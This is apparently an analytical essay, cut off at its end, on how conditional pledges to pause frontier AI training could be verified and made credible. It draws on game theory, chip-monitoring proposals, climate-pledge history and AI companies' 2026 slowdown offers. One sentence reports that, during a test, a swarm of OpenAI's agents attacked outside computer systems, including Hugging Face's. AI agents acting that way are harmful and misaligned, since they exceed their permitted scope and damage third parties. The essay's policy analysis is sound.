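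Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. A treaty with a signature condition has the same structure, since Ruritania's pause begins only after the required states have ratified the same text. The condition is not circular, because a state can ratify before anyone has paused.

These models assume that each side can see a great deal about the other. Tennenholtz's programs read each other's exact code, and a computer runs them as written. The divorce lawyers know each other's types. Governments can read each other's treaties, but they can't read a secret order to a military laboratory, and nothing forces a government to follow a treaty it signed. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a full theory would have commitments that grow gradually and that others can only partly observe, which would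 fit governments much better.

Exact matching is also fragile, since two programs that differ by a comma will defect against each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study pairs of programs in which each instead searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch and colleagues prove that these programs cooperate, as long as they can search through long enough proofs, although about 95 percent of the roughly 100 computer scientists who heard the puzzle expected mutual defection. They also prove that two programs end up defecting if each cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect.

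One proposal is that institutions might use a "cooperative affidavit" to imitate programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Representatives of each institution would inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a record showing that each will cooperate once it knows the other will. The theorem behind the proposal covers programs with full access to each other's code, so extending it to governments is only an analogy.

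The analogy does suggest that verified readiness would be a better condition for a pause. Before anyone stops training, inspectors could confirm that a government has passed the necessary law, listed its chips, opened its data centres to inspection and drafted the shutdown orders. A state can do all of this while its rivals are still training, so no state has to wait for another to pause first.

### Starting without anyone going first

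Once enough states have ratified and shown that they are ready, they can all stop on a common date. Each still takes a risk on that day, because it can't yet know whether the others have stopped. The size of the risk depends on how long inspectors need to find out.

The pledge can limit that risk by requiring signatures to start the pause and verification to continue it. Ruritania's text could end the obligation after ninety days unless inspectors have confirmed that every party has stopped. A deceived government would then lose ninety days instead of three years. However, a government that regretted joining could obstruct its inspectors until the pause expired, so the text would have to treat obstruction as a violation.

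States can also stop in small steps. If a full pause exposes a state to a loss of 100, ten equal steps limit the exposure at each step to 10. If a rival cheats at the fourth step, the honest state has given up 40 and the rival 30, so the honest state is only 10 behind, provided it can restart quickly. Stopping in steps takes longer, however. If inspectors need a month to check each step, the tenth comes nine months after the first.

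One party may still have to act first. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability and otherwise does whatever its opponent would do against it. The chance of unconditional cooperation keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A government could similarly take one small step unconditionally and make each later step depend on a matching step by others.

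Equal steps are hard to design, though, because switching off the same number of chips at each step doesn't reduce capability by the same amount. Suppose a country has a million H100s and switches off 100,000 at each step. After nine steps, the remaining 100,000 could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so most of the sacrifice would come at the end. Drafters could instead lower the cap on training runs in stages, but they would have to guess how much advantage a country would give up at each stage.

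Two governments may deadlock over information before they get to the pause, since neither wants to be the first to list its data centres. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* analyzes players who can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional on each other's, and finds that efficient outcomes remain possible if the conditions are not circular. The governments could, for example, give sealed lists to an intermediary who opens neither until both have arrived.

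### What inspectors could check in 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips manageable because so few companies can make them. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production.

Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only about 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

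A count of the chips in a country would also miss those its companies rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 advanced chips through a Japanese provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they must find out what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this when a project uses thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could start using these human methods with little preparation, but it is unclear how well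 they would work against loyal accomplices. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially.

Inspectors could also rerun a sample of a data centre's declared work and check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a whole cluster and the outside world, so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. The method does not cover clusters that a government hasn't declared.

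Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could analyze sensitive records without exposing them.

A pause that began sooner would have to rely on cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing access to the chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors can also confirm that the power is off. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that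 without preparation, an international pause might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. That would interrupt services people already use.

### What could stay hidden

Large data centres are fairly easy to find from space because they need unusual cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified buildings in satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

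The table combines their estimates for unconcealed sites with the time each site would need to reach two proposed caps. It assumes the chips run at 40 percent of their maximum speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | How it looks from outside | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Unmistakably large | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling for its size | 10 months | 3 days |
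| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or supermarket | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 80 years | 10 months |

A stricter cap is therefore much harder to verify. Inspectors enforcing Ruritania's cap of 10²⁶ can mostly ignore sites with 1,000 chips, but such a site could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ in a month. Deliberate concealment makes verification even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

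A cheat could also spread its chips across many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that any of the technicians visiting them might report it.

Inspectors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. Suppose again that the payoffs in the five-state example are annual and the pause lasts three years. A state that complies gets 21. One that trains in secret gets 1 a month until inspectors catch it and everyone goes back to racing. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching it each month, the cheating state can expect only about 10. Even a 4 percent chance would make cheating worth less than complying.

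This reassurance disappears if the cheat can gain a lasting lead before anyone notices. With a 10 percent monthly chance of detection, inspectors would catch a site with 10,000 chips nearly two-thirds of the time before it reached 10²⁶ operations. They would have only about one month to find a site with 100,000 chips.

Research on better algorithms is even harder to monitor, and it matters even to a pledge that only caps compute, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under the same cap. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually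 need to test them on more chips, and those larger experiments would be easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban, including reviews of computer code, sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers. He informally guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. That guess depends heavily on people doing the research, but AI systems already do a growing share of it, and Scher notes that they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

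Governments may have to leave out of a treaty whatever they can't check. During the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection. A pause treaty could similarly cover large training runs and leave out algorithmic research.

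### The cost of false alarms

Inspectors will sometimes suspect a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose ten members all comply, inspectors check each one every month, and each check has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. Inspectors should then expect two or three false alarms over the year's 120 checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹²⁰, or about 91 percent.

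A pledge that let one failed check end the pause would probably not last long. Ten honest states would all pass a monthly round only 82 percent of the time, so the first false alarm would come, on average, in the fifth or sixth month. If all ten had to pass in the same month before the pause could begin, each month would bring an 18 percent chance of needless delay.

Most alarms could be false even when the checks are quite good. Suppose one in every 200 checks involves a real violation, and the checks catch 80 percent of violations but also raise an alarm in 2 percent of cases with no violation. Only about 17 percent of alarms would then be real.

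Inspectors could follow up each alarm with a different method of the same accuracy. If its errors were independent of the first method's, the chance of a confirmed false alarm during a year would fall from 91 percent to about 5 percent, and 89 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. But inspectors would detect only 64 percent of violations instead of 80 percent. The second method has to use different evidence, because another look at the same satellite image would probably repeat the same mistake.

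### Who should rule on compliance

Inspectors can report that a warehouse draws 12 megawatts or that a data centre's records have a gap, but someone has to decide whether that is a violation. Each government could decide for itself. The draft by Scher and colleagues supports independent verification by the United States and China, so neither has to rely on the word of the other or of a foreign official. But a government looking for an excuse to leave could use the next false alarm. If the two powers had to agree on every finding, they would probably never find either one in violation.

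An independent panel would be fairer, but governments might struggle to choose its members. AI Futures Project points out that it would be harder for the United States and China to agree on outside auditors than for the United States to choose its own. For search warrants, Scher suggests an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. Governments could approve a list of such judges before the pause begins, so that a suspect couldn't block an investigation by rejecting every candidate.

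Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with a good panel, the parties would have to trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring equipment and the standards of evidence. They would also have to trust each other not to use the inspections for spying.

Before the pause begins, the panel should require each state to show that it is ready, since a mistaken refusal only causes a delay. Once the pause has begun, the burden of proof should move to whoever alleges a violation, because a mistaken finding could end the pause.

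A refusal to admit inspectors is much easier to judge than an ambiguous power reading, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand short-notice inspections of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has used this power, so it is unclear how a major state would respond. Random inspections, which MIRI also proposes, would let inspectors visit a site without one government having to accuse another.

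## What makes a conditional pledge credible rather than cheap talk

Inspectors can catch a government that breaks a pause, but its rivals have to decide whether to trust its promise before there is anything to inspect. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Cheap talk is sometimes believable, but when it isn't, a government can back its promise with something it would lose by breaking it.

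### When free statements are believable

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. If she would prefer a demanding job when her ability is high and an easy one when it is low, the employer can learn her ability by asking her. If she would want the demanding job either way because it pays more, the employer can't learn her ability from her answer.

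Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a promise about future behaviour. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together, one telling the other "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests, but a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both.

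The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise can be worth keeping if believed, yet give the listener no information. In his stag hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose Artemis promises to hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she does best by keeping her word. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing from it. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is more than 87.5 percent sure that Artemis will.

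A pause has the same problem. In the five-state example with annual payoffs, a three-year pause and a 10 percent monthly chance of detection, a state gets 21 by complying and about 9.8 by cheating. Suppose one state loses 12 a year by pausing, while the others lose 8. It would get only 9 by complying, so it would rather cheat. It would still sign, because 9.8 is better than the 0 it gets from the race, and the other states couldn't tell its signature from a sincere one.

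Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk helps more than Aumann's argument implies. They imagine one of two competing companies telling the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." A company that planned to cheat would make the same offer, yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, which suggests that such talk can still affect what they do. Laboratory evidence generally supports Farrell and Rabin's suspicion.

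### A test with written promises

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, who changed partners at random over ten rounds. In some sessions, one member of each pair sent the other a note naming a move. One version of the game used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, and two others reduced the loss from cooperating alone. All three versions produced similar results.

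| Game | Notes promising cooperation | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt without notes | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, sender writes and then moves | 95% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, sender moves and then writes | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma with notes | 79% | 2% |

The notes raised joint cooperation in the stag hunt from 16 to 86 percent without changing any payoffs. They were much less effective when receivers knew the sender had already moved. Of the six groups that played this way, two cooperated almost all the time and two others soon almost stopped cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, only about one in ten of those who promised to cooperate did so.

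Clark, Kay and Sefton found a smaller effect in an experiment where both players sent messages. The share of cooperative moves rose only from 19 to 42 percent. When Charness used the same payoffs with his one-way written notes, both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. The kind of message or the pool of students may explain the difference.

A cheap-talk promise from Washington could therefore be useful if Beijing thinks Washington would rather pause jointly than cheat. If Beijing thinks Washington mainly wants to win, the promise is about as believable as one in the prisoner's dilemma. A promise may also be less convincing from a government that has just approved an enormous training run, since it seems to have already decided what to do.

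### Costs paid in advance

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make their statements more believable. They can sink costs, for example by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word.

A government could sink costs for a pause by cancelling a public data centre or paying companies to postpone a training run. In the example above, an upfront cost of 10 would distinguish the two kinds of government, because the sincere one would still come out 11 ahead while the one that planned to cheat would lose slightly.

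A conditional pledge may never take effect, so an upfront cost brings back the risk of sacrificing for nothing. The sincere government should pay 10 only if it thinks the pledge has at least a 48 percent chance of taking effect. If the other four states decide independently, each must be about 83 percent likely to sign for the pledge to reach that chance.

A government that cancels a data centre to show it will keep its pledge can't recover the money it spent, but it can still cheat afterwards. The cancellation doesn't reduce what the government would gain from a secret training run, and a later government may have different goals.

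A penalty for cheating can be much smaller than an upfront cost. If a state loses 1 when inspectors catch it, the reluctant government gets about 8.8 by cheating and 9 by complying, so it complies. No state incurs the penalty if the pledge never activates. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) treats commitment and signalling as two separate ways institutions might influence states. In this example, the upfront cost only reveals what the government already intended, while the penalty changes what it wants to do.

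### Political costs of backing down

A leader can create such a penalty by making the promise in public. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled crises in which leaders suffer "audience costs" if they back down, and these costs grow as the public confrontation continues. For a pause, an American president could use a televised address to announce the exact cap, the countries that had to join, and the date on which American companies would stop if they did.

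Survey experiments suggest that the public notices broken promises. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about an imaginary country that objected to a US military base. Some learned that its leader had threatened to remove the base by force and then done nothing, and others that the leader had made no threat. The share who expected the leader's own people to approve was 28.6 percentage points lower in the group that learned of the empty threat. The drop was about the same for a dictator as for an elected leader. This is mildly encouraging for a pause that needs both the United States and China, although ordinary Americans may judge a foreign leader differently from the officials who would negotiate a treaty.

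A pause is a promise of restraint, and leaders also lose support for breaking such promises. Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In* that an American president lost support for entering a conflict after promising to stay out, though less than for failing to carry out a threat.

The historical evidence for audience costs is much weaker. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) looked for them in international crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of. Voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier statement, and the paper found no case of a dovish public punishing a leader for not carrying out a threat. In Chaudoin's *Promises or policies*, an experiment on trade agreements, people who already had views on trade policy also reacted only mildly to a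 broken commitment.

If this applies to AI, voters who want a pause would punish a president for abandoning it, but voters who want to win the AI race might welcome the decision. Audience costs would then be highest where the government already had a political reason to keep its word.

A president who wanted to abandon a conditional pledge could accuse another country of cheating or argue that new intelligence had changed the situation. A successor could say that they never made the promise. A numerical cap makes some of these excuses harder to use. Casler (2024) argues that emissions targets help voters recognize politicians who abandon climate commitments, and finds in American survey experiments that candidates who play down such commitments may lose support. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would not give voters a similar target to check.

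### Laws that take effect automatically

A government can also pass the necessary law in advance and have it take effect only when other countries act. Congress could pass a ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations that takes effect on the day China and the other required states ratify the same text. The pause would then begin without another vote in Congress.

American law has long allowed similar conditional commitments. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to impose duties on certain goods once he found that the exporting country was treating American products unfairly. More recently, several states passed abortion bans that would take effect if the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. South Dakota's ban, passed in 2005, took effect on the day of the ruling in 2022, but judges temporarily blocked similar laws in Louisiana and Utah.

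An automatic law is useful because the pause takes effect unless someone acts to stop it. Opponents in Congress would have to pass a repeal, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then get the president's signature or override a veto. In China, the Communist Party controls the legislature and could change the law much more easily, so a Chinese law would reassure Washington less than an American law would reassure Beijing.

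An American president could also fail to enforce the law. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, and he later extended the delay. A pause law could reduce this risk by letting people outside the government sue to enforce it. It should also take effect when the required ratifications appear on the treaty's public list. If it instead required the president to certify that other countries were "doing enough", the president could block it by refusing to certify.

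### Deposits held by a third party

States could instead each deposit money with a neutral institution, which would return it if too few states joined or if the pause ended without a violation. A state that broke the pause would lose its deposit. A refundable deposit suits a conditional pledge better than an ordinary upfront cost because a state whose rivals refuse to join gets its money back.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's two. One is a reducible cost, which a state incurs up front but can partly recover by following through. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more believable when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. A refundable deposit works similarly to a reducible cost.

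Hostile governments have used a third party like this before. In January 1981 the United States transferred about $8 billion in frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria authorized the money's release once the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Everyone could see whether the hostages had left. A bank could not tell as easily whether China had secretly trained a model, so it would need a ruling from the kind of independent panel that might oversee inspections.

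A government could try to recover its deposit by putting pressure on the panel or the bank's host country. The panel may also be lenient. In 2016, European Union governments found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their budget deficits, then set both fines at zero. Choosing a bank would also be difficult. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, so China would probably refuse to keep a large deposit in Europe.

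Setting a large enough deposit is a bigger problem. A deposit of $10 billion might deter a small state from breaking its pledge, but the United States or China could afford to lose it if a secret training run seemed likely to produce a lasting lead.

### Visible preparation

A government could also appoint the officials who would order the shutdown, rehearse stopping a large training run and restarting ordinary services, and let foreign inspectors into some data centres before the pledge takes effect. These steps are modestly expensive, and they show rivals that the government can do what it promises.

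A government can fairly easily reverse steps such as admitting inspectors, assigning officials and turning off chips. In June 2008 North Korea took a step that looked irreversible when it blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of foreign television crews. It expelled international inspectors the following April and had the reactor running again by about 2013, after engineers found another way to cool it.

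Early inspections have a more lasting effect, because a government can't take back what the inspectors have learned. If they have mapped a country's largest data centres, its rivals will still know where to look after the country expels the inspectors.

### What signing a treaty already requires

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties places a limited obligation on states before a treaty takes effect. In two situations, they must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

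A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification can easily escape the obligations arising from its signature by announcing that it won't join. The United States signed the International Criminal Court's treaty on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, John Bolton, an American official, sent the UN Secretary-General a three-sentence letter saying that the country did not intend to join and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. Russia made a similar announcement about the same treaty in 2016.

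The second is when a state has ratified but the treaty is not yet in force. The duty then continues as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention sets no time limit, so lawyers can argue about when a delay becomes undue. Article 18 does not let such a state end the duty simply by declaring that it won't join, but Russia's withdrawal of its test ban ratification shows that a state may take back its consent while it waits.

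The duty probably wouldn't require any state to pause early, but a state might violate it by rushing to finish a model so far above the cap that the pause would merely protect its lead. Even then, there might be no court where another state could bring a complaint. The United States isn't a party to the Convention, but it accepts many of the Convention's rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

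Article 18 is therefore most useful as a source of warning. A government that wants to be free of it has to announce its intention, so the other signatories can reconsider before they stop anything. Article 18 does not apply to political declarations, so it provides no such warning if the pledge is only a declaration.

### The European Union's 30 percent offer

In March 2007 European Union leaders made two pledges on climate change, one of them conditional. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2007) describe the first as a firm independent commitment to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 20 percent from 1990 levels by 2020. The second was an offer to cut emissions by 30 percent as part of a global agreement, provided that other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and that more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately".

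The offer had no figure for a comparable reduction, no list of the advanced developing countries and no outside judge. Observers doubted it from the start. An American diplomatic cable, published by WikiLeaks as *cable 07BRUSSELS809* (2007), reported that most people saw the offer as a public relations ploy to get the United States to discuss new targets. EU leaders repeated the offer in similarly vague language in December 2008, a year before the Copenhagen climate summit.

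Around the time of that summit, countries responsible for about 80 percent of global emissions made pledges. The United States offered a cut of about 17 percent from 2005 levels. Whether this was comparable to the EU's cuts depended on the starting year. The American offer was a cut of only about 4 percent from 1990 levels, far less than the EU's 20 percent. But the EU's 20 percent target was a cut of about 14 percent from 2005 levels, so the American offer looked slightly more ambitious with that starting year. It still fell short of the EU's 30 percent target, which was a cut of about 25 percent from 2005 levels. The EU had never specified which year to use or which of its targets the others had to match.

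Japan also promised a 25 percent cut from 1990 levels if all major economies joined a fair agreement with ambitious targets, and Australia made its larger cuts depend on what others did. Each of these governments could wait for the others and still claim to be keeping its word.

The EU then had to judge whether its own condition had been met. The European Commission's *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (May 2010) concluded that the conditions were "clearly not met", without setting out a test that other countries had failed. The same document made the deeper cut look affordable. The recession had already brought emissions to about 14 percent below 1990 levels, and the estimated cost of the 20 percent target in 2020 had fallen from at least €70 billion to €48 billion. Going to 30 percent would add about €33 billion, for a total of €81 billion, which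 was at most €11 billion more than the EU had originally expected to pay for the smaller cut.

Member states disagreed about what to do. On the day the Commission published its analysis, France and Germany emphasized that the offer was conditional, according to Agence Europe's *Commission communication on impact of and options for increase*. In June, environment ministers decided that they needed more discussion, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 to return to issue of 30% greeenhouse gas emissions reduction target* (2010). Poland, which generated most of its electricity from coal, later blocked a stricter target. DW's *Poland vetoes EU CO2 targets* gives that target as 30 percent, while Bankwatch's *Poland rejects EU money for jobs and energy independence at Environment Council* (2012) gives 25. Foreign governments could not have known whether Poland would accept a stricter target even if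 they met the EU's condition.

The EU never adopted the 30 percent target, though its emissions in 2020 were about 31 percent below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic. The condition was too vague for anyone to prove that the EU owed the deeper cut. Its leaders may have been sincere in 2007, and other countries did offer less than they had hoped. A pause that depended on "comparable restraint" by China would leave an American president just as free to say the condition had not been met. Ruritania's text is much better in this respect because it counts only formal ratifications.

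### Whether conditional pledges only publicize intentions

The EU's offer fits a sceptical view of all such pledges. A government willing to pause alongside its rivals can do so without a pledge, while an unwilling one can set a condition it expects won't be met and still win praise for the offer. If nothing punishes a broken promise, a government will do whatever it prefers when the time comes.

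Research on climate pledges gives some support to scepticism about conditional pledges. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports that more than 120 countries have made climate commitments that explicitly depend on money or on action by others. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in major emitting countries, the researchers found no evidence that one country's conditional pledge made people elsewhere want larger cuts at home. Only an unconditional pledge that went beyond what respondents already wanted had an effect, and it was small. People were also less willing to send money to poorer countries that combined conditional pledges with little unconditional action. The researchers suggest that voters may take such pledges as a sign that a country isn't serious.

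A pledge can affect what a government does without changing its preferences. A government may want a joint pause but keep racing because it doubts that its rivals will pause. Publicizing its intention may change what its rivals do, and therefore what it does too, as the players' notes did in Charness's stag hunt experiment.

The climate experiments also measured public opinion, and Aklin and colleagues found that people mostly wanted their own country to act whatever other countries did. A government that fears losing an AI race to China has a stronger reason to care what China promises.

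The EU's offer was also not a good test of a binding pledge. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) say free riding occurs under the Paris Agreement because most national pledges are unconditional, and propose commitments that are conditional and binding. If the condition is precise and violations are penalised, a government can't escape by interpreting the condition in its favour. Even a small penalty can sometimes make a state comply when it would otherwise have cheated, as with the reluctant government in the five-state example.

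A government that would rather race than join a unanimous pause can make a vague offer for the publicity, but it has good reason to refuse a penalty that would bind it. Its rivals could therefore respond to a vague offer by proposing a precise text, with a law that takes effect automatically and a deposit. A refusal wouldn't prove bad faith, since the government might distrust the inspectors or the bank holding the deposit, but the others could learn from its reasons what to negotiate next.

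## Conditional slowdown offers by AI companies

AI companies went further than governments in 2026, and some of their leaders said they would slow down or stop if others did. The table applies the questions from Ruritania's text to these offers. For comparison, it includes steps that companies took without waiting for others to act.

| Offer or step | Who is bound | What activates it | What it requires | Evidence | How it ends |
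|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's answer, January | Nobody | Every company and country joining | A pause of unstated scope | Unstated | Unstated |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Anthropic | Anthropic leading the race and seeing a significant risk of catastrophe | Delaying development | Anthropic's own judgment | Anthropic loses its lead or rewrites the policy |
| Anthropic's offer, June | Anthropic | Other leading developers verifiably doing the same | Slowing or pausing | Verification systems that nobody has built yet | Unstated |
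| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing | Giving outside evaluators the access that staff have | The evaluators' reports | Either company can stop |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies | Signing | Controls, audits and board oversight | Internal and outside auditors | No legal penalty for leaving |
| OpenAI's "common limits", November | Developers that agree | Agreement on a first limit | Not training past a certain test score | Scores that companies can't yet compare | Monitoring methods reach a milestone |
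| Anthropic's new steps, November | Anthropic | Nothing | A 14-day wait and a six-week delay | Mostly Anthropic's own statements | Anthropic can end the wait; the delay lasts until at least January |

### Offers before September

In January an interviewer asked Hassabis, who co-founded and now chairs Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if every other company and every country joined. He said he thought he would. Any one company could prevent such a pause by refusing to join, so he risked nothing by saying so, and his answer is little evidence of what he would do if only the half-dozen leading developers were willing.

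From 2023, Anthropic's scaling policy for managing catastrophic risks included a promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company replaced this with a promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped alone while competitors raced ahead.

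Under the new promise, Anthropic may continue if a rival is level with it, so the promise is weakest when the race is close. If every rival paused, though, Anthropic would soon be ahead and might then have to delay too. A rival couldn't rely on this, because Anthropic would decide for itself whether it was leading and how serious the danger was.

Anthropic made a more recognizable conditional offer on 4 June. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as writing "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its closest competitors verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped.

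Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own offer specified none of these. Anthropic didn't name the other developers or say how much they had to slow down, and "we expect" is a prediction rather than a promise. If two companies had both made this offer, each could also have ended up waiting for the other.

OpenAI made no such offer. It had argued in a report the day before that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

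### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

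Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for other companies, and Amodei called on governments to require those companies to take it too.

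Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the replies came within nine hours. Elon Musk, head of the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Early that afternoon, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed to be paced. In the evening, Hassabis said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through.

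Only Altman matched a specific commitment. Huamani and Chan reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026), Anthropic's version includes desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. Such access doesn't slow anything by itself, but it is useful for a later pause because outsiders can learn how a company trains its models before anyone has to stop.

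That night David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. His challenge is a fair test of steps a company can take alone without falling too far behind. But refusing to slow down alone is weak evidence that a conditional offer is insincere, because a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may still be unwilling to fall behind by itself.

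Amodei had already written that if American companies together slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He later said that lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Suppose the lead is nine months and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The Chinese companies catch up after eighteen months, by which time the American companies have delayed their progress by nine months. At three-quarters speed, catching up takes three years, but the delay is still nine months. American companies can't gain more time than their lead, however gradually they slow down. Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" to work on safety, so China would probably have to slow down too.

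### The White House Accord

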